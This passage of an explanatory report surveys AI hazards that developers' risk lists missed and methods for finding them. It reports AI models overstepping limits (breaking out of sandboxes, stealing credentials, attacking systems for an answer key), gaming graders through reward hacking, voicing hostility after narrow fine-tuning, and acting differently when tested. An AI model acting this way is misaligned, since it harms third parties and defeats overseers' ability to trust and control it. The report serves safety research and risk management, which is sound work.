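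The exact rates are less certain than the effect. Betley and colleagues had GPT-4o score each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment with human values, and counted anything below 30 as misaligned. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites evidence that changing the judge or the cut-off substantially changes the rates for the same answers. *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment* reports that a small model seemed to show the effect even after training on benign data. Reading the answers directly showed that the usual method had wrongly counted several kinds of response as emergent misalignment. These are good reasons not to compare percentages between experiments, but they don't explain why insecure and secure code gave such different results under the same judge.

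### What other researchers had expected

The discovery began with a different project, on whether models can describe behaviour they have learned. In an exchange quoted in Mowshowitz's *On Emergent Misalignment*, Betley explained that his team had trained models on insecure code to see whether they would report writing it. The team also asked the models whether they were aligned with human values. The models gave themselves much lower scores than before, so the researchers decided to check whether they had actually become less aligned.

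Before publishing, the researchers who discovered emergent misalignment surveyed other researchers who did not know the results. Respondents read a long list of possible experimental outcomes, with the real ones mixed in, and rated how surprising each would be. They found the real results highly surprising, especially the mentions of Hitler and the hostility to humans. The survey is unusually good evidence about foresight because it was done before the paper came out, after which several people claimed to have known all along.

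A few people had come close to predicting the result. Colin Fraser said he had predicted it and was still surprised by it. Mowshowitz describes Fraser's prediction as a general one, that changing some of a model's preferences would disturb others unpredictably. The writer Gwern asked whether the result was evidence for the "Waluigi effect", an older conjecture that training a model to play one character makes the opposite character easier to bring out. Neither idea would have led a developer to ask a coding model about world domination. Betley and colleagues write in the supplement to the *Nature* paper that, to the best of their knowledge, no one had predicted this type of behaviour.

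### A villain learned from the web

The leading explanation is that the model has already learned something like a villain's persona, and narrow training brings it out. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for this persona inside GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into separate features, each a direction in that activity. They picked the 1,000 features, out of 2.1 million, whose activity had increased most after training on bad answers. They then strengthened and weakened each one in turn to see which changed the model's behaviour.

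The feature with the strongest effect was called the "toxic persona". In ordinary text, it is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o give malicious answers, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better.

Wang and colleagues propose that a model learns many characters from its pre-training text, including bad ones. When fine-tuning rewards bad answers, making a bad character more active is an easy way to produce them. But that character also has opinions about humanity, so the model starts expressing those too. Consistent with this, some reasoning models rewarded for wrong answers referred to a "bad boy persona" in their chain of thought.

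Two papers from 2026 support parts of this account. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found similar features in four open-weight models and searched a million web documents for text that activated them. The search repeatedly turned up stories about villains, domination and harmful agency. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) found that four unrelated subjects shared a small set of persona directions that existed before any fine-tuning.

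A rival idea was that fine-tuning reverses a model's safety training. Betley and colleagues found the effect in a base model, which has had no such training, so reversal can't be the whole explanation. It is still unclear why narrow data has such broad effects. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, from November 2026, describes the question as contested.

### Learning to cheat

Few developers would deliberately train a product on insecure code, but many train models by reinforcement learning on tasks that a program grades. A model may find a way to get the reward without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. If such cheating implies bad intent, as unexplained insecure code does, learning to cheat could have similar effects.

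Experiments have produced different results on how far the effects spread. Betley and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which learning to cheat on harmless tasks caused emergent misalignment. Wang and colleagues trained a model to cheat on real coding problems and found no emergent misalignment on their main test, although the model became more deceptive and more willing to sabotage oversight.

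In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test at Anthropic, training a model the size of Claude Opus on 80 of the company's real training environments that they knew a model could cheat. In simulations, the model broke out of its sandbox, stole credentials and attacked other organisations' systems to get an answer key. It also gave advice on building biological weapons when this would satisfy a grader. The version from before this training never made an unauthorised attack.

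The same model appeared aligned where there was no obvious grader. Qi and colleagues found no evidence that it tried to preserve itself or sabotage research, and they say the problem would be very hard to spot with normal tests of its behaviour. In *Mysteries Of AI Generalization*, Scott Alexander notes that insecure code affected the model's answers on almost everything, while cheating affected only tasks that looked graded. He suggests that a model may treat cheating a grader as having an acceptable purpose, much as it treats writing insecure code for a security class. This is speculation, but it would explain why the misalignment did not spread further.

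The training conditions were realistic. ITmedia's *Anthropic、Claudeの「逸脱」事例を受け安全対策を強化 報酬ハッキングの問題も指摘* reports that, after a review in April 2026, Anthropic found reward hacking, broken tasks or configuration errors in more than 10 per cent of the reinforcement learning environments it was using. Two months earlier, it had discarded three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview because of signs of reward hacking. Qi and colleagues tentatively conclude that cheating in training is a plausible risk factor behind that summer's cyber incidents, including the Hugging Face breach.

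### Preventing and reversing it

The original form of emergent misalignment is easy to reverse. Wang and colleagues further trained a GPT-4o model that had been trained on insecure code, using 120 examples of secure code, and its misaligned answers fell to 0.1 per cent. The same amount of correct health advice, which is unrelated to code, cut them to 0.5 per cent. Eliezer Yudkowsky, usually one of the most pessimistic writers on AI, thought the original finding was "possibly" the best AI news of the year so far, because it suggested that a model's good traits are linked too. He did not expect this to last in a superintelligent system.

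Emergent misalignment can also be prevented during fine-tuning. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* reports that blocking the persona directions throughout fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7 per cent to zero, but editing the model's weights afterwards did not remove the disposition. Steering a finished model partly worked in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026). Training on risky financial advice raised the misaligned rate of Meta's Llama-3.3-70B from zero to 40.7 per cent, and pushing the model's internal activity towards honesty lowered the rate only to between 20.8 and 24.2 per cent.

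Cleaning the training data helps, but it is hard to know when the data is clean enough. When Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad examples, misalignment appeared when a quarter of the health answers were subtly wrong, or when three-quarters of the code was insecure. Bad data can also look harmless. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (2026) describes an experiment in which a misaligned model generated number sequences. The researchers removed every sequence containing one of 34 numbers with negative associations, such as 666, but training on the rest could still make another model misaligned.

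All of these remedies require a developer to know about the problem first. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in their own method, which began with a misbehaviour that others had already identified and that was easy to reproduce.

### Why a capability threshold could not have caught it

Like ChatGPT's flattery, emergent misalignment is a change in how a model tends to behave, so a capability test can miss it. The original GPT-4o could already recommend a crime, and training on insecure code made it more likely to do so.

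Google DeepMind's levels for deceptive alignment, added the same month Betley and colleagues reported their result, would not have helped either, because they concerned models that could evade oversight. The models trained on insecure code stated their opinions openly when asked, behavior that Mowshowitz describes as obviously evil and without any strategy.

A propensity test would also have had to cover the right subject. Suppose a company fine-tunes a model on car-repair advice, some of it wrong. Its testers would naturally ask about cars, and they might find and correct the bad advice. They would have little reason to ask how to make money quickly, but one of Wang and colleagues' car-repair models answered that question with "Rob a bank".

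A trigger word makes the problem worse. If the word appears in a share $q$ of test questions and the model then misbehaves with probability $r$, the chance of seeing at least one bad answer in $n$ independent questions is

$$P = 1-(1-qr)^n$$

If a trigger word appears in one of every 100,000 questions and makes a model misbehave half the time, a developer who asks 10,000 questions has about a 5 per cent chance of seeing the misbehaviour. These figures are invented, but they show how a model could pass even a broad test.

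### Whether new abilities appear suddenly

The size of the model matters too. Betley and colleagues found more emergent misalignment in GPT-4.1 than in GPT-4o, very little in GPT-3.5 and almost none in GPT-4o-mini. A developer who tested only a small, cheap model might have concluded that emergent misalignment does not occur.

The researchers chose the word "emergent" partly for this reason. In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues had defined an emergent ability as one that is "not present in smaller models but is present in larger models", so nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. If dangerous abilities appear this way, safety margins like the one in Anthropic's 2023 policy may not work.

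In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied that many of the jumps come from how researchers score the models. Suppose a sum has a ten-digit answer, and a model gets each digit right with probability $p$, independently of the others. If only a fully correct answer counts, its score is $p^{10}$. As $p$ rises steadily from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9, the score jumps from 0.1 per cent to 2.8 per cent to 35 per cent. Counting correct digits instead would show steady progress.

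This is a strong reply to the claim that models change abruptly inside, but a weaker one to the worry about safety. A cyberattack that is 90 per cent correct may do nothing, so the all-or-nothing score can be the one that matters. A smoother measure gives warning only if someone chooses it in advance and it keeps following the same trend. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) checked the second condition by reviewing existing data on how performance at particular tasks changes with scale. It found predictable trends in only 39 per cent of cases.

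Emergent misalignment looks less sudden than it did at first. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) used other narrow datasets, such as bad medical advice, and produced the effect in models with as few as half a billion parameters. The effect grew with model size in most of the model families they tried. Whether tests on small models reveal the hazard therefore depends on which dataset researchers try.

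Researchers can now predict some of the effect. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that a model's internal activity on a test question before narrow training could help predict how aligned its answer would be afterwards. Wang and colleagues saw the toxic persona feature become more active when only 5 per cent of the training data was bad, while their behavioural test still showed no misalignment. These results help researchers forecast a behaviour they have already described, but could not have put emergent misalignment on a list of risks in 2024.

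### What nobody could foresee and what nobody had tested

Before February 2025, emergent misalignment was even less expected than persuasion or flattery. The survey suggests that developers would not have found it by consulting more widely, because the experts they might have asked did not expect it.

Emergent misalignment was discoverable with 6,000 examples, an existing model and a few questions on subjects the examples didn't cover. Mowshowitz thinks nobody had found it because researchers rarely trained models to do clearly bad things to users, and did not follow up the oddities when they did. Quintin Pope, another researcher, commented that it is hard to notice side effects of fine-tuning that "you didn't know you should be looking for". Researchers lacked a reason to look until Betley's team got one by chance from another project.

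It is harder to argue that the harm from cheating was unforeseeable. Qi and colleagues write that they had long worried that reward hacking might teach a model to pursue rewards by any means available. Yet Anthropic admits that its pre-release audits did not reveal misalignment as severe as its models showed in the 2026 cyber incidents. It has since added to its tests a hacking exercise that has no legitimate solution. The exercise does not depend on any discovery made in 2026, so Anthropic could have tested for this part of the hazard earlier but did not.

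Developers may remain unable to predict which unrelated behaviours a new dataset will change. Some of the same researchers later trained a model to give the nineteenth-century names of birds, and Alexander recounts that it began to answer like a person of that century, saying that a woman's place was in the home. The researchers already knew by then that narrow training could change unrelated behaviour, but a developer can't test how every dataset affects a model's answers on every subject.

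## Methods for finding hazards that are not on the list

Betley's team discovered emergent misalignment while studying something else. Developers can also search for unlisted hazards deliberately, but almost none commit to doing so in their safety frameworks.

### What developers promise

In December 2025, researchers at the nonprofit SaferAI published *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, which they later revised. They scored twelve developers' frameworks on 65 criteria, one of which is whether the developer commits to a process for identifying unknown risks before it releases a frontier model. The process could look for new risk areas or new routes to harm within an area already on the list.

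A process inside the company counts for 70 per cent of this criterion, and one run by outsiders for 30 per cent. To score well, a developer must also explain what time, resources, access and expertise the searchers will have, and why these are enough. A framework scores 0 if it leaves the subject out, 10 per cent if it barely acknowledges it, and 100 per cent if its commitment could hardly be better.

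Nine of the twelve developers scored 0, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Amazon had the highest score, 10 per cent, for indicating that its testing might turn up novel risks. G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates, and the chipmaker NVIDIA each got 10 per cent for the internal part and nothing for the external part, which makes 7 per cent. (SaferAI helped to write G42's framework.)

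This criterion is worth only five percentage points of the overall score, because it makes up a fifth of a section that is worth a quarter of the total. Anthropic scored zero on it and still came first overall, with 34 per cent. Some companies did better on a separate criterion about looking for novel risks after release. Meta scored 63 per cent on that one, but nine of the twelve companies scored 10 per cent or less.

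A company that scored zero has made no written commitment to search for such hazards, but it may still search. SaferAI notes that Anthropic described open-ended testing in 2022, but gave it no credit because the practice was not in its framework and might have ended. The assessment used Anthropic's May 2025 policy, which was rewritten in 2026. Some laws now require developers to identify risks, but a company that never promised a voluntary search can drop it without telling anyone.

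### Expert red-teaming

In red-teaming, people attack a system to find out how it can cause harm. Developers often give them a list of known dangers to test, but open-ended red-teaming aims to discover risks that nobody has described. The developer recruits people with varied expertise and lets them use a model before its release. These testers follow up and report anything odd, and the developer decides which reports deserve a proper test.

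OpenAI used more than 100 outside red-teamers for GPT-4o. The GPT-4o system card, published in August 2024, describes people in early testing, including red-teaming, whose language suggested they were forming a bond with the model, such as "This is our last day together". Open-ended testing had found a hazard, emotional attachment, that none of OpenAI's tracked categories covered. OpenAI took another fourteen months to make emotional reliance a standard safety test.

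A team of testers is too small to find most rare failures. If 100 people have 200 conversations each, they have an 18 per cent chance of seeing a failure that occurs once in 100,000 conversations. If 800 million weekly users have only one conversation each, the same failure will occur about 8,000 times a week. Testers also can't observe a harm that takes years to develop, such as doctors losing their skill at reading scans.

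The conditions under which outside testers work can limit what they find or publish. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026), a literature review of unsolved problems at each stage of risk management, cites studies suggesting that testers who see only a model's outputs detect too few risks. Deeper access would help, but developers worry about theft and leaks. In many early audits, the developer also chose and paid the outside assessor, set the scope, and could sometimes block the publication of bad results.

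Developers may not add a hazard to the list even after they find it. SaferAI also checked whether developers commit to updating their risk models when red-teaming reveals something new. Eleven developers scored 0 per cent and NVIDIA scored 10 per cent.

### AI auditors

Hiring experts is expensive, so researchers have started to use AI models to investigate other models. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) introduced a free tool that works in four steps:

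1. A researcher writes a "seed instruction" in ordinary language, describing a situation and what to look for.
2. An auditor model plays the user and simulates the tools and files that the target model needs. It can rewind the conversation and try another approach.
3. A judge model scores the conversation on 36 scales. One of them, "misaligned behavior", is a deliberate catch-all for anything concerning.
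4. Researchers read the most interesting conversations and revise their instructions.

Anthropic tried the tool on 14 models with 111 seed instructions. Five models each served as both auditor and judge, which produced, for each target, 555 conversations and 2,775 sets of scores.

In the audits, researchers gave models powerful tools and told them to act independently. The models sometimes tried to report an organisation for wrongdoing that was explicitly harmless, such as putting sugar in sweets or releasing clean water into the ocean. Anthropic inferred that the models were responding partly to the plot, in which an employee discovers a secret, and not only to whether anyone was in danger. A test that used only serious crimes could have made the same behaviour look like good judgement.

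Testing a suspicion takes much less effort with Petri, but someone usually still has to come up with it. Anthropic found that models of the time were not very good at inventing strategies from scratch and worked best with specific instructions from people. They were better at turning one instruction into many variants. Some of Anthropic's instructions were very loose, including one that told the auditor to communicate only with up and down arrows and try to make the target misbehave.

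Later experiments suggest that the auditor depends heavily on such guidance. Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026), in *Audit tools of the trade*, had Petri test coding agents for reward hacking, which they scored from 1 to 10. When they gave the auditor records of the target's behaviour on a related benchmark, the average score rose for all four pairs of auditor and target, in one case from 1.7 to 6.1. When they replaced the records with just the abstract of the paper that introduced the benchmark, most of the increase remained.

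A short description of the kind of cheating to look for helped the auditor find much more of it, but nobody can write such a description for a hazard nobody has thought of. The evidence is limited, because Slater and colleagues ran only about 20 audits for each combination, and the increase disappeared when they described the same behaviour differently. Giving the auditor a real codebase for inspiration also cut one pair's score from 4.8 to 1.3, so a low score can reflect how the audit was set up as well as how safe the model is.

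Another problem is that a model may behave better if it recognises a test. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added measures against this, along with 70 new scenarios. Dish, an add-on for the third version, can test a model with the real system prompt and surrounding software used in deployment. Anthropic has since handed Petri over to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, to give people outside the company more reason to trust the results.

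Other researchers start from recordings of real work. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) takes public coding sessions in which nothing went wrong and has the auditor continue them. Anthropic used some of its internal coding sessions in a similar way to test Claude Mythos 5. These recordings can contain details an auditor wouldn't have invented, but they come from past uses of AI, so they are less helpful for anticipating the hazards of a new kind of product.

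AI auditors can also miss hazards because of their own safety training. *ANCHOR* (2026) reports that existing auditors either refuse to play a malicious user or fail to get the target to do the harmful work, which makes misuse look less likely than it is. Slater and colleagues had a similar problem when OpenAI's safeguards blocked some requests from their GPT-5.6 Sol auditor as possible cybersecurity risks.

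### A hazard analysis of a chat assistant

Engineers in older industries often look for hazards in a system's design before anyone uses it. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method Nancy Leveson developed at MIT, treats accidents as failures of control. A system can cause harm even when every component works as intended, because of how the components interact.

Analysts begin by naming the losses they want to prevent, such as a user's death, and the hazardous states that could lead to them. In one such state, the assistant strengthens a belief that endangers the user.

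They then draw a diagram of who controls what and what feedback each controller receives. The developer controls the assistant through training and standing instructions. The assistant influences the user through its replies. The developer receives feedback mostly as ratings, complaints and usage figures.

Next, they ask four standard questions about how each action in the diagram could be unsafe. The table shows this for one action, in which the assistant directs a distressed user to human help.

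| How the action could be unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| The assistant doesn't take it when the user needs it | The user hints at a crisis, and the assistant carries on with the previous subject |
| The assistant takes it when it does harm | Someone who is only sad gets a hotline number and stops talking about the problem |
| The timing or order is wrong | The assistant suggests help only after an hour of agreeing with a delusion |
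| It stops too soon or goes on too long | The assistant suggests help once and never returns to the subject |

Finally, the analysts work out why each of these might happen. The assistant might agree with a delusion because its training rewarded agreement. The developer might not notice, because a user whose delusion the assistant has confirmed may well give it a thumbs-up. The feedback would then look positive while the problem got worse.

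This analysis identifies much the same hazard as ChatGPT's flattery in 2025, without assuming a malicious user or any new capability. It is easier to write in hindsight, but the questions about timing, duration and feedback are standard ones that an analyst would also ask about an aircraft. In 2025, Simon Mylius applied STPA to a published sketch of a safety case for controlling AI systems and concluded that the method could identify causes that less structured methods might miss.

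STPA is weaker when the analysts don't know that two parts of the system are connected. A diagram of OpenAI's ExploitGym tests would have shown agents in separate sandboxes and left out the connection between them through a service for installing software. A careful analyst might still have asked what would happen if the isolation failed. Emergent misalignment would have been much harder to find, since nobody had a reason to connect training on insecure code with a model's opinions about humanity.

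Other structured methods use prompts to widen people's thinking. In a Hazard and Operability Study, engineers apply words such as "no", "more" and "less" to each part of a process and ask what would follow. Ziosi and colleagues warn that methods designed for systems with clear boundaries are harder to apply to general-purpose AI. Users can keep finding new uses for a chat assistant, so engineers can't work through them all as they would the valves in a chemical plant.

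### Experts and scenarios

A developer can also look for hazards by asking people who know the setting where the harm would occur, instead of starting from a design. It might ask each expert separately how the system could do damage, so that the most senior person doesn't influence the others, and then bring them together to compare answers. The group can turn the most plausible answers into scenarios by working forwards from a new ability or backwards from a disaster.

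The choice of experts affects which hazards are found. A psychiatrist, for example, gave the early warning about chatbots and delusions. In the hospital example, a panel of AI researchers might discuss how accurately the model reads scans, while a radiologist would be more likely to ask what happens to doctors who stop reading them.

Standards bodies already recommend consulting a wide range of people. Ziosi and colleagues cite a standard that suggests consulting pedestrians, parking enforcers and disability advocates, among others, about self-driving cars. They add that developers have few systematic methods for involving the people a system affects, and often don't use the ones they have. With a general-purpose model, it can also be unclear who those people are.

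Consulting experts can't reveal hazards that none of them suspects, as the survey on emergent misalignment showed. Scenarios have similar limits. The British government has commissioned scenarios that range from gradual adoption of AI to global catastrophe, but Ziosi and colleagues point out that developers usually assess a model early, while many harms appear only after other companies have built the model into their products.

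### Learning from real use

After release, a developer can study how people use a model, but reading their conversations would invade their privacy. Anthropic described one solution, a tool called Clio, in December 2024. A model extracts features such as the topic from each conversation and leaves out private details. Clio then groups similar conversations, summarizes each group and arranges the groups into a hierarchy. It discards groups so small that a summary might identify someone. Analysts see only the summaries.

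Clio found a network of automated accounts that were using Claude to write spam meant to raise websites' search rankings. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but the pattern across accounts showed abuse. Testing the model before release could not have revealed this pattern, because it arose from how the customers organised their work.

This kind of analysis can also show when people start using a product for a new purpose. In June 2025, Anthropic reported that 2.9 per cent of conversations with Claude were "affective", meaning that people sought emotional support, advice or companionship. If OpenAI had regularly collected similar figures for ChatGPT and made someone responsible for acting on them, it might have added tests for personal advice earlier.

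Clio's privacy rule hides rare problems. If a dangerous pattern involves only a dozen people, Clio may discard the group or merge it with a harmless one. Conversations also reveal little about what happens afterwards. A developer could learn from them that hospitals were using its model to read scans, but it would need the hospitals' records to find out which tumours had been missed.

Ziosi and colleagues list this as an unsolved problem. They distinguish data on where organisations deploy a model, how people use the resulting products, and what harm follows. Different organisations hold these data, often in incompatible forms, and most disclosure is voluntary. Combining the data could reveal the hospital problem, but would raise difficult questions about patients' privacy and who should pay for the work.

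### Incident databases and lists of risks

Incident databases collect harms that have already happened. People submit news stories and other reports to the AI Incident Database, and editors group those about the same event. The OECD's monitor gathers news reports automatically. Designers of a new product can look up what went wrong with similar ones.

In 2023, the AI Incident Database recorded the reported suicide of a Belgian man after long conversations with a chatbot on the Chai app. That was two years before the first lawsuits over deaths linked to ChatGPT. One case couldn't show that the chatbot had caused the death, but it justified asking how other chatbots behave in long conversations with people in distress.

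These databases mostly contain events that attract attention. Ziosi and colleagues note that voluntary reports favour harms that interest the public, which are not necessarily the most likely or the most severe. An incident also needs a date and a victim, and the hospital example would provide neither, since no single death would look unusual. Nor can the databases include kinds of harm that haven't happened yet.

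The MIT AI Risk Repository collects risks that researchers and institutions have described, whether or not those risks have caused harm. Its first version, from 2024, sorted 777 risks from 43 earlier lists into seven domains and 23 subdomains. On average, each list covered only about a third of the subdomains. The repository has since more than doubled in size.

A developer could go through the repository line by line and write down why its framework omits each risk that it leaves out. This would have caught several hazards in this account. For example, the repository includes excessive reliance on AI, and a later version added risks from interactions between AI systems. The review would not have caught emergent misalignment before February 2025, because nobody had published the finding. Ziosi and colleagues repeat a warning from earlier research that a long taxonomy can seem more complete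 than it is.

### Estimating what is missing

Statisticians have ways to estimate how much a collection lacks. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a database contains 200 incidents of 30 types. Twelve of the types have occurred only once, and six have occurred twice. The Good-Turing estimate, which grew out of codebreaking in the Second World War, gives the chance that the next incident will be of a new type:

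$$P_{\text{new}} \approx \frac{f_1}{N} = \frac{12}{200} = 6\%$$

Here $N$ is the number of incidents and $f_1$ is the number of types seen exactly once. Those types were nearly missed, so their number helps estimate how often an incident belongs to a type that is not in the database.

Another formula, called Chao1 after the statistician Anne Chao, estimates the smallest likely number of unseen types:

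$$\hat{f}_0 = \frac{f_1^2}{2f_2} = \frac{12^2}{2 \times 6} = 12$$

where $f_2$ is the number of types seen exactly twice. The true total would then be at least 42 types, not 30. If most of the rare types had turned up twice instead of once, the estimate would be lower, because the database would be starting to see the same things again.

Both formulas assume that incidents arrive independently from a fixed mixture, but AI keeps changing. In 2024, no database could have held an incident in which 700 AI agents cooperated to attack a company, because nobody was running agents that could do it. When a new product makes a new type of harm possible, the old figure of 6 per cent no longer applies.

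Biased reporting can make the list look more complete than it is. If one death linked to a chatbot makes the news, journalists look for similar cases, and a type of harm recorded once is soon recorded ten times. Both estimates then fall, even though the database is no better at detecting other types of harm. Harms that never reach the database, such as the missed tumours, don't affect either estimate.

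The results also depend on how the editors define a type. If they split three of the types seen twice into two types each, the database would have 18 types seen once and three seen twice. With no new incidents, the chance of a new type would rise from 6 to 9 per cent, and the minimum number of unseen types from 12 to 54.

These estimates are therefore better for challenging a claim that a list is complete than for supporting one. A list is incomplete if a database with fixed definitions keeps receiving new types, but new types may also stop appearing because reporters have lost interest. Neither formula estimates how severe the unseen types would be.

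### Which methods noticed real hazards first

The table shows how people appear to have first noticed six hazards or warning signs, and what happened next.

| Hazard or warning sign | How people noticed it | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional attachment to GPT-4o | Early testing, including red-teaming, by August 2024 | OpenAI made it a standard test in October 2025 |
| Flattery in ChatGPT's April 2025 update | Some staff testers felt that the model was slightly off | OpenAI released the update, then withdrew it within days |
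| Emergent misalignment | An experiment on a different question | Other researchers studied its causes and ways to prevent it |
| Models reporting harmless acts as wrongdoing | Automated audits with Petri | Anthropic ran further experiments |
| OpenAI's agents using a message board | An internal team saw it, and a monitoring tool later raised an alert | The tests continued, and agents broke into Hugging Face |
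| Grok undressing people in photographs | People were already using it this way before the edit button appeared | X restricted the feature after millions of images |

Standard capability tests were not the first to identify the hazard in any of the six cases. In most, someone noticed behaviour they had not set out to measure. This favours methods that can reveal unexpected behaviour, such as open-ended testing and reading conversations, over adding more fixed tests.

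This table includes only hazards that became public, so it is not a sound basis for ranking the methods. If red-teamers found a problem and the developer quietly fixed it before release, outsiders would probably never hear of it. STPA doesn't appear in the table, but few AI developers are known to have used it, so its absence is not evidence that it doesn't work.

In four of the six cases, a company had a warning, or could easily have had one, well before it acted. OpenAI's staff had already seen the message board, so more searching would not have helped much there. A risk register might have helped more. Ziosi and colleagues describe this common risk management practice, in which an organisation records each risk, how it found the risk and what it assumed. If the register had also named a person who had to respond by a certain date, the team that saw the message board in late May would have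 had someone to warn, and that person would have had to decide whether the tests should go on.

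## Catch-all clauses and the burden of proof for unknown risks

When a developer learns of a hazard that is not on its list, it can usually decide whether to act on it. A law can take away some of that choice, but legislators, like developers, can't name a hazard that nobody has thought of.

A safety trigger can use a closed list or an open clause. Suppose a town council wants to protect people walking in a park. It could ban cars, motorcycles and mopeds, or it could ban any vehicle that endangers pedestrians. When electric scooters appear, they are allowed under the list until the council amends it, but the broader ban may already cover them. The drawback of the broader ban is that a rider can't just check a list and has to guess how dangerous the warden thinks a scooter is.

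California's law on the most capable AI models uses a closed list, while the European Union combines a short list with an open clause.

### The EU's definition of systemic risk

The EU places extra duties on developers whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk". Under the EU AI Act's *Article 3*, such a risk has three features:

- It is specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models.
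- It has a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the model's reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.
- It can spread at scale across the value chain, which includes the businesses that build products on the model.

The EU AI Act's definition of systemic risk covers a very wide range of harms and sets no minimum number of deaths or financial loss. Recital 110 lists examples from major accidents to the spread of false content, and states that systemic risks are "not limited to" them. The definition covers a much narrower range of causes, because the risk has to be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models.

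In July 2025, the European Commission published a voluntary code of practice that gives developers one way to meet these duties. Its *Safety & Security Chapter* covers systemic risk. The independent experts who led the drafting considered the link to advanced capabilities the core of the definition of systemic risk. They wrote the chapter for about 5 to 15 companies and urged the Commission to enforce it only for risks specific to frontier AI.

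### How a developer looks for a fifth risk

A developer that signs the code must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. It must also look for others before it puts a model on the market:

1. It lists risks that the model might pose to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society. It has to draw on a set of examples that includes public mental health, privacy, concentration of power and non-consensual intimate images. It also has to consider past incidents, near misses, experience with similar models and any warnings from the EU's AI Office.
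2. It analyses each risk. For example, it considers whether the harm would grow with the number of users, set off other harms or be hard to reverse. Possible sources include a model's capabilities, its propensities and the context in which people use it.
3. It decides which of these risks are systemic.
4. It writes scenarios for each systemic risk, runs tests, and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be.
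5. It decides whether each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable. If not, it must reduce the risk before going ahead, and may have to restrict the model or withdraw it.

This is far more than most developers promise in their own frameworks. A developer has to define measurable capability levels for the four named risks, but it can use different criteria for any other risk if such levels don't suit that risk. Doctors' loss of skill at reading scans could therefore qualify even though no test of the model would measure it.

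Two of the hazards that the code's drafters gave as examples later caused serious harm, so naming a hazard did not ensure that developers would prevent it. The drafters named non-consensual intimate images five months before X users began undressing people with Grok's edit button. They also listed "colluding" with other AI systems as a possible source of risk a year before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

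The third step gives the developer most of its freedom, because the developer can list a risk and then conclude that it is not systemic. The chapter also requires open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour, but as part of analysing risks that the developer has already identified, though this testing may still reveal others.

The developer must describe its search for risks in a report to the AI Office, so an official can ask why a risk is missing. It must update the report if people start using the model in a materially different way and this undermines its case that the risks are acceptable. A rule like this could have prompted OpenAI to review ChatGPT when many more people began asking it for personal advice. But the public may see only a summary of the report.

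### What "reasonably foreseeable" demands

Neither Article 3 of the EU AI Act nor the code's glossary defines "reasonably foreseeable" by itself. Article 3 does define "reasonably foreseeable misuse" of an AI system as unintended use that may result from "reasonably foreseeable human behaviour" or from interaction with other systems. This definition makes clear that other AI systems count, but it doesn't explain what makes misuse reasonably foreseeable. Teichmann's *Risk, Reasonableness, and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* describes the resulting duty as anticipating such misuse and applying measures that reflect the state of the art.

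In law, "reasonably" usually refers to what a careful person in the same position would have expected. A developer isn't excused for failing to think of a hazard that a competent developer would have thought of.

Under that standard, flattery was foreseeable in 2025 because researchers had published evidence of it in 2023. Emergent misalignment probably was not foreseeable, since it surprised even researchers in the field. But the experiment that revealed it was simple, and a careful developer might have run something like it.

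The code supports a demanding reading of "reasonably foreseeable". It requires developers to use state-of-the-art methods, which it defines as going beyond accepted best practice. It also invokes the precautionary principle for risks that scientists can't yet assess fully, and directs developers to project current adoption rates forward when they identify risks. A regulator could argue that a developer should have foreseen whatever a search of that quality would have found. But the term can't cover a truly unknowable hazard, because no search would reveal it.

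The definition covers "actual" effects as well as foreseeable ones, so a harm that has already happened counts whether or not it was foreseeable. A developer could therefore have a duty to deal with a hazard that nobody had predicted.

### A model text and a real one

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), written for a hypothetical developer, shows how a company might write the open clause into its own framework. METR published the August and November versions side by side. The hypothetical developer always assesses the four named risks. In the November version, it chooses additional risks according to whether they stem from its models' advanced capabilities, could have a significant impact at scale and could spread across the value chain.

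These criteria closely follow the EU definition, so the wording adds little to what the code already requires. The August version is more useful on one point, because the company promises to explain in its model cards, the documents that accompany a release, which risks it considered and why it included or excluded each one. Outsiders could then see how widely it had searched. METR does not believe its example would reduce risk to an acceptable level, and does not present it as what it would recommend without the legal requirements.

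OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework covers only the same four risks as the code. OpenAI may have examined others in reports that only the AI Office sees, but a reader couldn't tell from the framework which ones.

### California's closed list

California's SB 53, as enacted in September 2025, concerns "catastrophic risk". This is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of the following:

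- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- act without meaningful human oversight in a cyberattack, or in a way that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

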